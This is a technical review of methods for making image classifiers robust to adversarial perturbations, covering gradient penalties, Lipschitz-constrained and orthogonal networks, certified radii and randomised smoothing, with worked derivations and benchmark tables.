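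Researchers have also used local linearity to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) does this by penalising the linear approximation error. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that keeping the loss highly linear might be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

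### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest version, an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient g at unmodified images. They weighted the cross-entropy by 0.8 and ε‖g‖₁ by 1.2, with ε = 4/255 rescaled to match the network's normalised pixels. Starting from a pre-trained Swin-B transformer, they trained for 100 epochs with double backpropagation. For comparison, they trained the same network on images perturbed by 3-step PGD.

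| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the largest radius, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. It also had slightly higher clean accuracy and used about 60% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy again grew with the radius, from 0.4 to 4.5 points. Adversarial training might have done better at the two smaller radii if it had been trained at those radii. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 1.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

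The result also held in checks for gradient masking. Perturbations from the adversarially trained network reduced the tested network's accuracy to 63.59%, while 100-step PGD on the tested network's own gradients reduced it to 54%. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based searches changed its success rate by only 0.02 points.

To first order, one-step adversarial training penalises the same quantity as the gradient penalty, but on the same architecture it suffered catastrophic overfitting, while training with the gradient penalty didn't collapse. At one point the network trained with the one-step method had 52% accuracy against a one-step attack but 9.78% against 100-step PGD.

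Measurements of the two robust networks suggest that the remaining gap arises because a penalty applied only at x constrains the network less elsewhere. At clean images, both networks' loss gradients had an average ℓ2 length of 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training, and their curvatures were similar. But from a clean image towards an attacked one, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. Its average linearity error within the radius was more than twice that of the other robust network.

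The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the network to concentrate the gradients of likely classes on the edges in each image, without penalising the gradients' size. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier gradient penalties had failed to compete on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit in a network applies to its input. ReLU, the long-standing choice, turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. The researchers put each function into the same pre-trained ResNet-50, fine-tuned it briefly and then trained it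 with both methods. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty but only 1 under adversarial training. The difference arises because the gradient penalty requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the input gradient with respect to the weights. A weight update changes the input gradient both by strengthening or weakening connections through active units and by switching units on or off. In a ReLU network, the calculation omits the second effect because the derivative of ReLU's slope is zero on both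 sides of the kink and undefined at the kink. An update that should lower the penalty can therefore raise it. GeLU's slope changes continuously, so the calculation includes both effects.

Even smooth networks trained well at these penalty weights only with an adaptive optimiser, such as Adam, and a small initial learning rate. Some gradient penalties do work with ReLU, which Finlay and Oberman used in their CIFAR-10 networks. Their penalty may have worked because its finite-difference estimate compares loss values, which remain continuous across a kink, but the two studies also differ in dataset, architecture and penalty weight.

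The best amount of activation curvature for adversarial training is less clear. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low curvature largely prevents the loss of test robustness that often occurs late in training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that the curvature can also be too low. The best results came from activations with a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10. An activation with a maximum of 7 reached 54.79% robust accuracy, compared with 51.69% for GeLU, whose maximum is below 1.

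### Penalties that follow the data: TASER

A Jacobian penalty treats every input direction alike, although some changes to an input should alter the answer. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use the distribution of the training data to decide which directions to penalise. They first reduce the network's output to a single number f, such as a smooth version of the margin. They then estimate s, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's density, which points towards inputs that are more typical of the training set. The penalty is the average of

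(Δf + s · ∇f)²

The Laplacian Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to each input variable, so it measures curvature. The second term measures how fast f changes along s. In general the two terms can offset each other, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee that slope and curvature are both small, except for certain data distributions.

A simplified version of the penalty, without the Laplacian, had the intended effect on data lying close to the surface of a 40-dimensional sphere in an 80-dimensional space. It cut the network's sensitivity to movement off the surface from 0.827 to 0.055, while sensitivity along the surface stayed almost the same, at 6.217 compared with 6.117.

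Kozyra and Reinert then added the full penalty to five kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, including PGD training and TRADES, with no data augmentation. They averaged accuracy under AutoAttack and a gradient-free attack, both at a radius of 8/255. The mean gain was 6.32 points, and clean accuracy fell by 0.49 points. The baselines were weak, however, with 17.8% to 27.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

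The gain disappeared when training used randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, which most developers use. The table shows a separate test with TRADES.

| Augmentation | AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES | AutoAttack accuracy, TRADES with TASER | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | −1.3 points |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% | −6.9 points |
| Flips and crops | 34.4% | 25.7% | −12.2 points |

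With full augmentation, TASER lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points. Augmentation alone had raised it by 12.4 points, more than TASER added in any of these runs. Kozyra and Reinert suggest that their fixed density model gave misleading directions for the augmented images, but they did not test this separately.

Their experiments on image corruption, such as noise and blur, are consistent with that explanation. They trained the classifier on augmented images but computed the penalty on the originals, and accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 73.36% to 81.78%. An ordinary Jacobian penalty, which needs no density model, reached 81.39%.

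## Lipschitz constraints: from a penalty to a guarantee

The penalties described so far measure smoothness at or near the training images, so none of them limits how sharply a network's output can change around a new image. A Lipschitz constant limits this change for every pair of inputs. If a developer knows an upper bound on the logits' Lipschitz constant, the margin of any prediction gives a radius within which no attack can succeed. It is hard to build a network whose constant is known and small while keeping its margins large.

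### From a margin to a safe radius

Suppose the logits have a Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the top class a leads the next class by a margin M. A perturbation of length ε changes the vector of logits by some Δz, where

‖Δz‖₂ ≤ Lε

The lead of class a over another class j falls by Δzⱼ − Δzₐ. This is the dot product of Δz with a vector that has 1 in position j, −1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead falls by at most √2·Lε. Class a leads every other class by at least M, so the prediction cannot change as long as

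ε < M / (√2·L)

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers the winning logit and raises a rival by the same amount.

With a margin of 1.2, the safe radius is 0.85 if L = 1 but only 0.028 if L = 30. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness when L is unknown. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a change to the image within a distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its guaranteed radius was about 0.24.

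For the linear classifier with a score of 2 and a weight norm of 4, the formula gives the true distance to the boundary, 0.5, if the two logits are plus and minus half the score, because √2·L is then 4. In a deep network, the margin rarely falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, so the certified distance is usually shorter than the true one.

The certificate also works for other norms. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the divisor is 2L, where L now bounds the ratio of the largest change in any logit to the largest change in any input value. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a refinement that uses a separate constant for the lead over each rival class, instead of one L for all the logits. This can increase the radius when the lead over the closest rival changes more slowly than the general bound allows.

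### What the constant implies for the output distribution

A known L also provides the bound on the KL divergence that virtual adversarial training lacked. The derivation uses the log-sum-exp function,

A(z) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

whose gradient is the softmax output. Let z and z′ be the logits at two inputs, and p and q the corresponding output distributions. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

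KL(p ‖ q) = A(z′) − A(z) − p · (z′ − z)

The right-hand side is the gap between A at z′ and the straight-line estimate of A made from z. Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. It depends on how much the gradient of A changes on the way from z to z′, and this gradient is softmax, which has a Lipschitz constant of ½, as Luo and colleagues prove. After a distance t along the path, the slope can exceed its starting value by at most ½t. Adding up this excess over the whole distance ‖z′ − z‖ gives at most ¼‖z′ − z‖². If the logits are L-Lipschitz and the inputs are ε apart, then

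KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ¼L²ε²

For the same linear classifier, L² is 8. The bound is 0.02 for a step of 0.1, where the actual divergence is 0.0093, and 0.72 for a step of 0.6, where the actual divergence is 0.50.

By Pinsker's inequality, this KL bound gives a safe radius of √2/L times the lead in probability. For the panda photograph, where the lead is 0.73, that radius is 1.03/L, while the margin certificate gives 1.41/L. The KL radius is never larger than the margin radius, because the lead in probability is never more than half the margin. Developers who want a guarantee therefore work with the logits directly.

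But a small KL divergence at the training images doesn't bound the global Lipschitz constant L, even if the search there finds the true maximum. The network may be much steeper elsewhere. At the training images themselves, the divergence can be small despite steep logits if the output saturates or all the logits rise together.

### Why the product of the layers is a loose bound

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks. The usual substitute comes from the layers. If one layer magnifies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 3, the two together magnify them by at most 9. In general,

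L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix W. Singular values are the factors by which W stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. ReLU has a constant of 1, so in a plain ReLU network the bound is the product of the spectral norms.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a tight bound only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.3, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by 0.9. The bound is ten times too large, which makes any certified radius based on it ten times too small.

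This error grows with depth. A 2018 analysis by Virmaux and Scaman, cited by Luo and colleagues, found that if the most-stretched directions of successive wide layers were unrelated, the true constant would be smaller than the product by a factor of about π for each connection between layers. For ten layers, that is a factor of almost 30,000. In trained layers these directions are related, so the real error is different, but the calculation shows that the product may greatly overestimate the true constant.

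Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, also loosen the bound. The block's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 plus the constant it would have without the skip connection. For 50 blocks that would each have a constant of 0.1 without skip connections, the bound is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, even if the blocks' contributions often cancel in practice.

A tighter calculation after training would have limited benefit, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the network's true Lipschitz constant small. Developers therefore control each layer's constant during training, and choose layers for which the product of these constants is close to the network's true constant.

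### The Parseval penalty

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it preserves every distance. The linear parts of a chain of orthogonal layers therefore preserve distance too, and the product bound is exact for them.

Cisse and colleagues proposed a penalty in 2017 that pulls each layer towards this condition. Their Parseval networks add

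(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F

to the loss for every weight matrix. In terms of the singular values σ, this is β/2 times the sum of (σ² − 1)². Brau and colleagues point out that gradient descent on the penalty alone, with both β and the learning rate at ½, updates each singular value by

σ ← σ(3 − σ²)/2

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. A standard algorithm from 1971 for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix uses the same calculation.

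During real training, each update also follows the gradient of the classification loss, which pulls W away from orthogonality, so the matrix ends up only approximately orthogonal. If 20 layers each finish with a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is about 2.65, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 would overstate the radius by that factor. A developer can still obtain a valid certificate by computing upper bounds on the final spectral norms and multiplying them. That calculation provides the guarantee, while the penalty only keeps the product small enough for the certified radius to be useful.

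### Spectral normalisation

In 2018 Miyato, who had led the work on virtual adversarial training, and other colleagues proposed a stricter approach called spectral normalisation, originally for training image generators. It divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm, so the layer applies W/‖W‖₂. The layer's Lipschitz constant is then 1 at every training step, provided the norm is computed accurately.

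Power iteration, which virtual adversarial training uses to find the most sensitive direction, can also estimate the norm of W. It multiplies by W and its transpose in turn, then measures how much W stretches the result. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, starting from an equal mix of the two directions, the first estimate is 1.84 and the second is 1.99. The estimates approach 2 from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radius, by about 8% after one iteration in this example.

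Dividing by the spectral norm also shrinks the smaller singular values. The matrix in the example then has singular values of 1 and 0.5. After ten such layers with the same directions, a difference along the weaker direction shrinks by a factor of about 1,000. Images that differ mainly in that direction get almost identical logits, so their margins are tiny. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds object detectors with known Lipschitz constants, notes that small singular values also weaken the training gradients, so it keeps all singular values close to 1.

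### Orthogonal layers by construction

An orthogonal parameterisation removes the need for a penalty. The developer trains an unrestricted matrix θ and passes it through a formula whose output is always orthogonal. One such formula is the Cayley transform:

A = θ − θᵀ
W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The matrix A is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses the sign of every entry. Transposing I − A therefore gives I + A, and the factors in WᵀW cancel to leave I.

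Suppose θ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the transform gives

W = [ 0.6  −0.8 ]
    [ 0.8   0.6 ]

This is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It maps the difference (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5. W remains a rotation whatever value the optimiser gives θ. However, Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections.

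Image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. A convolution written out as a matrix is too large for the Cayley transform. A Fourier transform splits a convolution with wrap-around edges into a small matrix for each spatial frequency. The layer applies the Cayley transform to each of these matrices, multiplies the Fourier-transformed input by the results, and transforms back. This adds a forward and an inverse Fourier transform to every layer, including at test time. Other methods avoid Fourier transforms by composing small orthogonal kernels, or by rescaling a kernel until its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

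Activation functions also matter. ReLU maps all negative values to zero, which erases distances between them that an orthogonal layer has preserved. Many Lipschitz networks instead sort the values within small groups, which only rearranges them. GeLU, which worked well with gradient penalties, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13, so twelve GeLU layers would multiply the product bound by about 4.3.

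### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

A parameterisation requires evaluating the formula and differentiating through it in every training step. Manifold optimisation instead trains W itself and changes the update rule so that W stays orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices.

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
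2. Remove the part of G that points off the surface, which leaves g = G − ½W(WᵀG + GᵀW).
3. Compute the skew-symmetric matrix S = −αWᵀg, where α is the learning rate.
4. Replace W with W·exp(S). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

The matrix exponential in step 4 requires a lot of computation, but *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of it. Large networks train with small learning rates, so S is usually small, and for the smallest updates the first three terms of the series, I + S + ½S², are accurate enough. The optimiser adds further terms as S grows and computes the full exponential only when the Frobenius norm of S reaches 1.

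The approximation's small errors accumulate. In two dimensions, a rotation by 0.03 radians computed this way stretches distances by about one part in ten million, which would add up to 0.1% after 10,000 steps. Hu and colleagues therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. Without this correction, certified accuracy in one CIFAR-10 test fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

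According to Brau and colleagues, no one has found an update of this kind that acts directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a small kernel that acts on a single channel and preserves all distances can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes information between positions by shifting some channels one step up, down, left or right. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift ensure that different combinations of features move in each block. The activation takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

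The CIFAR-10 network had 62.2% clean accuracy without the shifts and 85.0% when it shifted a quarter of the channels. Shifting all the channels reduced accuracy to 79.0%, possibly because the network lost information about where features had been.

### Why the loss has to seek large margins

Fixing L at 1 doesn't restrict which decision boundaries are possible in principle, because a developer could divide any classifier's logits by its L without changing its predictions. But this would also shrink the margins, so a network with L = 1 can be accurate and still have certified radii close to zero. To certify an image at radius ε, the network needs a margin above √2·Lε, and the training loss has to reward margins that large.

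The simplest such loss is a hinge, max(0, √2·Lε − M), where M is now the correct logit minus the highest wrong one. With L = 1 and a radius ε of 36/255, or about 0.14, the required margin is about 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.30 adds nothing.

A smoother version subtracts an offset m, typically √2·Lε, from the correct logit before applying softmax and cross-entropy. It also divides all the logits by a temperature t and multiplies the resulting loss by t. The temperature controls how strongly the loss still acts on images whose margin already exceeds m. For example, with two classes, an offset of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, the gradient on each logit has magnitude 0.05 at t = 0.1 and 0.43 at t = 1, out of a maximum of 1. Higher temperatures therefore continue to widen margins that are already sufficient, which raises certified accuracy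 at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

*LiST* (2026) observes that dividing the logits by t is the same as multiplying L by 1/t, and chooses L instead of using a temperature. Such rescaling does not make a trained model more robust, but it can affect what a network learns when the Lipschitz constant is fixed during training. The network then cannot widen the gaps between its logits by increasing its weights, so any extra margin has to come from moving the decision boundary away from the images.

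Another approach, GloRo, adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's logit plus √2·Lε. For a prediction with a margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the extra class is 0.71 above the runner-up at ε = 0.5, so the original class still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, the extra class is 1.41 above the runner-up and has the highest score, so the prediction is not certified. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes trains accuracy and certification together. LipNeXt uses a related loss, EMMA, which adjusts the offset to the competing class that is currently closest.

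### How much accuracy Lipschitz networks can certify

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, set new records for networks of this kind. It is the most recent image classifier in Brau and colleagues' review from later that year. The table compares it with earlier networks on CIFAR-10, all trained without extra data. The Cayley network uses the transform described above, and AOL rescales its layers to make them almost orthogonal. LiResNet penalises a bound on its Lipschitz constant, and BRONet builds orthogonal layers from reflections.

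| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

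The small LipNeXt beats BRONet at both radii with slightly fewer parameters, so size alone doesn't explain its advantage. AOL remains ahead at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is 10 to 13 points lower. Without extra data, making LipNeXt larger raised clean accuracy but eventually lowered certified accuracy. Adding images from a generative model solved this problem, and a version with 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet with generated images reached 87.2% and 78.3%.

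These ℓ2 radii are very small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two-thirds of a step on the 255-step scale. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can produce a perturbation 12 times as long. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 75.28% robust accuracy, but this was measured with an attack over a much larger region, so LipNeXt's 73.2% is not comparable with it.

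ImageNet had been the main weakness of Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of two radii.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
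| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt more than doubled LiResNet's clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy was 8 points higher. At a radius of 36/255, it led BRONet by 3.6 points without generated images, but by only 0.5 points when BRONet used them, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less, and going from 64 layers to 128 brought no gain.

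The certificate also extends to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a perturbation of length ε can move the whole output by at most Lε, so an attacker has to divide that movement among the pixels. Suppose four pixels have individual safe radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the attacker's radius is 0.2. Checking each pixel separately would certify only the fourth. But the squared safe radii of the changed pixels can add up to at most 0.04, the square of the attacker's radius. Changing the two weakest pixels uses 0.02 and the third would need another 0.04, so at most two pixels can change. The calculation only requires sorting the pixels, and certifying an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes less than 0.1 seconds. Massena and colleagues measured it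 as about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable certificates.

### When the certificate itself is wrong

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round numbers and approximate spectral norms. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues examined GloRo's reference code and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if every certificate were correct.

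Power iteration contributes to this risk because it underestimates each norm. If ten layers each had the 8% error from the earlier example, the certified radius would be 2.25 times too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early gives a smaller radius that is still valid. Rounding during training can also matter. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, and its certificates assume that the final matrices are orthogonal, so a developer who needs a strict guarantee must also bound how far the matrices are from orthogonal.

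### Why attention has no global constant

Most of today's large models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention layer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, each represented by a vector. It scores each token against the others, converts the scores to weights with softmax, and returns a weighted average of the tokens' values for each token. Each score is a dot product between tokens, so doubling the input quadruples it.

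A small example shows why no single L can cover every input. Let each token be a single number, with all the layer's weights equal to 1, and take the three tokens q, s and −s. The output for the first token is

(q·exp(q²) + s·exp(qs) − s·exp(−qs)) / (exp(q²) + exp(qs) + exp(−qs))

The slope of this output with respect to q at q = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. The first token acts as a switch between the other two, and the switch becomes more abrupt as they move apart.

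Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are limited in size, but the known bounds are large. Luo and colleagues report one that contains n(n + 1) times the square of the input's norm, where n is the number of tokens. For an image cut into 196 patches, n(n + 1) is 38,612. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, makes the problem worse because its slope grows without limit as the values within a token become equal.

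One replacement scores tokens by their negative squared distance instead of their dot product. In the example, distant tokens get almost no weight, and the slope at s = 10 is about 1 instead of 67. *CertViT* (2023) reports that this version is Lipschitz if the layer applies the same weights to both tokens being compared. Its Lipschitz constant is still high, though, and simply forcing it down left both clean and certified accuracy very low. Other designs use a scaled cosine similarity, which limits the scores, and replace layer normalisation with plain centring. Brau and colleagues consider these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

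In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) found that no Lipschitz transformer outperformed LiResNet. Later work has mostly kept the general layout of transformers but removed attention. Like LipNeXt, *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces attention with a shift that has no trainable weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

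### Softer penalties for prototype classifiers

A developer can also penalise violations of a chosen constant without enforcing it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) applies this to prototype classifiers, which assign an input to the class of the most similar stored example, or prototype. A network φ maps each image to a short vector called an embedding, and the classifier compares distances between embeddings. If the nearest prototype of the predicted class is 1 away and the nearest prototype of any other class is 3 away, the embedding can move by half the difference, or 1, without changing the predicted class. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the image can safely move by 0.5.

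To encourage a small constant, Khan and colleagues create a neighbour y of each training image x by adding Gaussian noise, and penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

The penalty is zero for any pair that respects the target L, which they set to 0.032. It needs no search for harmful perturbations.

The effect was clearest on MNIST. Under 40-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy, while accuracy fell to almost zero for every network without it. In an attack that searches for the shortest successful perturbation, the average ℓ2 length was 2.93 with the penalty and 1.57 without it. On CIFAR-10, that length was 0.194 with or without the penalty, although the penalty gave some improvement under PGD at small radii. With the penalty, the prototype classifier's clean accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.4% to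 67.2% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

The trained networks did not reach the target constant. Among the sampled neighbours, 25% of pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 violated it, and the average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target. The stretch measured at random neighbours is also a poor estimate of the stretch in the worst direction, as the earlier experiments with noise showed, so the true constant could be far higher. Khan and colleagues accordingly describe the networks' robustness as empirical. Lowering the target would not necessarily lengthen the safe radius, because it also pulls the embeddings together, which shrinks the distances on which the margin depends.

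They also report a mistake from their preliminary experiments that could affect tests of any regulariser. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. The penalty doesn't affect the classifier's decision, so including it diverted the attack from changing that decision and made the networks look much more robust than they were.

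## Randomised smoothing and the regularisers that support it

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for any classifier, however steep, by averaging its answers over random noise, whereas a Lipschitz network gets its guarantee from layers that limit its steepness. The certified radius is large only if the classifier gives the same answer under most of that noise, so developers use regularisers to make its answers more consistent. On ImageNet, randomised smoothing certifies many more images than Lipschitz networks do, but each certificate requires running the classifier thousands of times and has a small chance of being wrong.

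### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, the base model. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often on noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + δ) = c )

Each value in the noise δ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the top class's share of these votes and p_B the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

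R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer of g. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of draws fall below 1.28.

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16. With more classes, the top class doesn't need a majority. For example, shares of 0.45 and 0.2 for the top two classes give a radius of 0.18 at the same σ.

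The proof looks for the worst possible base model. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input by r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof uses only one fact about f, that it assigned class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. To lose as many votes as possible after the move, f should give the other class to the points that became relatively more likely. For a point u, the new probability density divided by the old one is

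exp( (r · (u − x) − ½‖r‖²) / σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far u lies in the direction of r. The worst base model is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to r, and its vote share for A after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖r‖/σ )

Class A's share of the votes stays above one half as long as the perturbation's length ‖r‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves class A with at least 75% of the votes.

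No proof from p_A and p_B alone can give a larger radius, because f could be that linear classifier. For example, the linear classifier from earlier sections has a score of 2 and a weight norm of 4, so its distance to the boundary is 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes its score by an amount with a standard deviation of 2, so 84% of the noisy copies keep their answer, and the certified radius is also 0.5.

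### Estimating the votes

No one can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so the procedure estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. They took 1 − p_A as the upper bound on p_B, and the procedure abstained unless the bound on p_A was above one half. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the likely winner, the bound is about 89.7%, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63, compared with 0.64 for an exact share of 90%.

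At a confidence level of 99.9%, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius. Across 10,000 test images, that allows an average of up to ten overstated radii. The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

The certificate guarantees that no perturbation shorter than R changes g's answer, but an attacker may still be able to prevent an answer. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie, and a procedure that estimates the vote from a limited number of noisy copies will then often abstain.

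### A Lipschitz bound for any base model

The certificate also follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any function with values between 0 and 1, let p(x) be its average over the noise around x. Cohen and colleagues cite a result, published shortly after their own, that σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A perturbation of length ε can therefore lower σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and raise σΦ⁻¹(p_B) by at most ε each. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε, so the answer cannot change if ε is less than half the original gap, which is R.

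The randomised smoothing certificate uses the same argument as the margin certificate for Lipschitz networks, with σΦ⁻¹(p) in place of the logits. Rescaling the base model's logits doesn't change any votes, so the radius grows only when the votes on the noisy copies agree more.

Averaging at test time, unlike a penalty in training, smooths the output around every new image, so it can support a guarantee. The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier. The base model may be as easy to attack as before when it is run once without noise.

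### Why the base model still needs training

The theorem holds even if the base model classifies noisy images badly, but the smoothed classifier is then usually wrong, or no class is clearly more probable than the others. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64, so the noisy image is unlike anything in a training set of clean photographs.

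Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of adding noise in training at σ = 0.5. Without it, smoothed classifiers had certified accuracy of 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, even at a radius of zero. With it, the figures were 63.4% and 56.5%.

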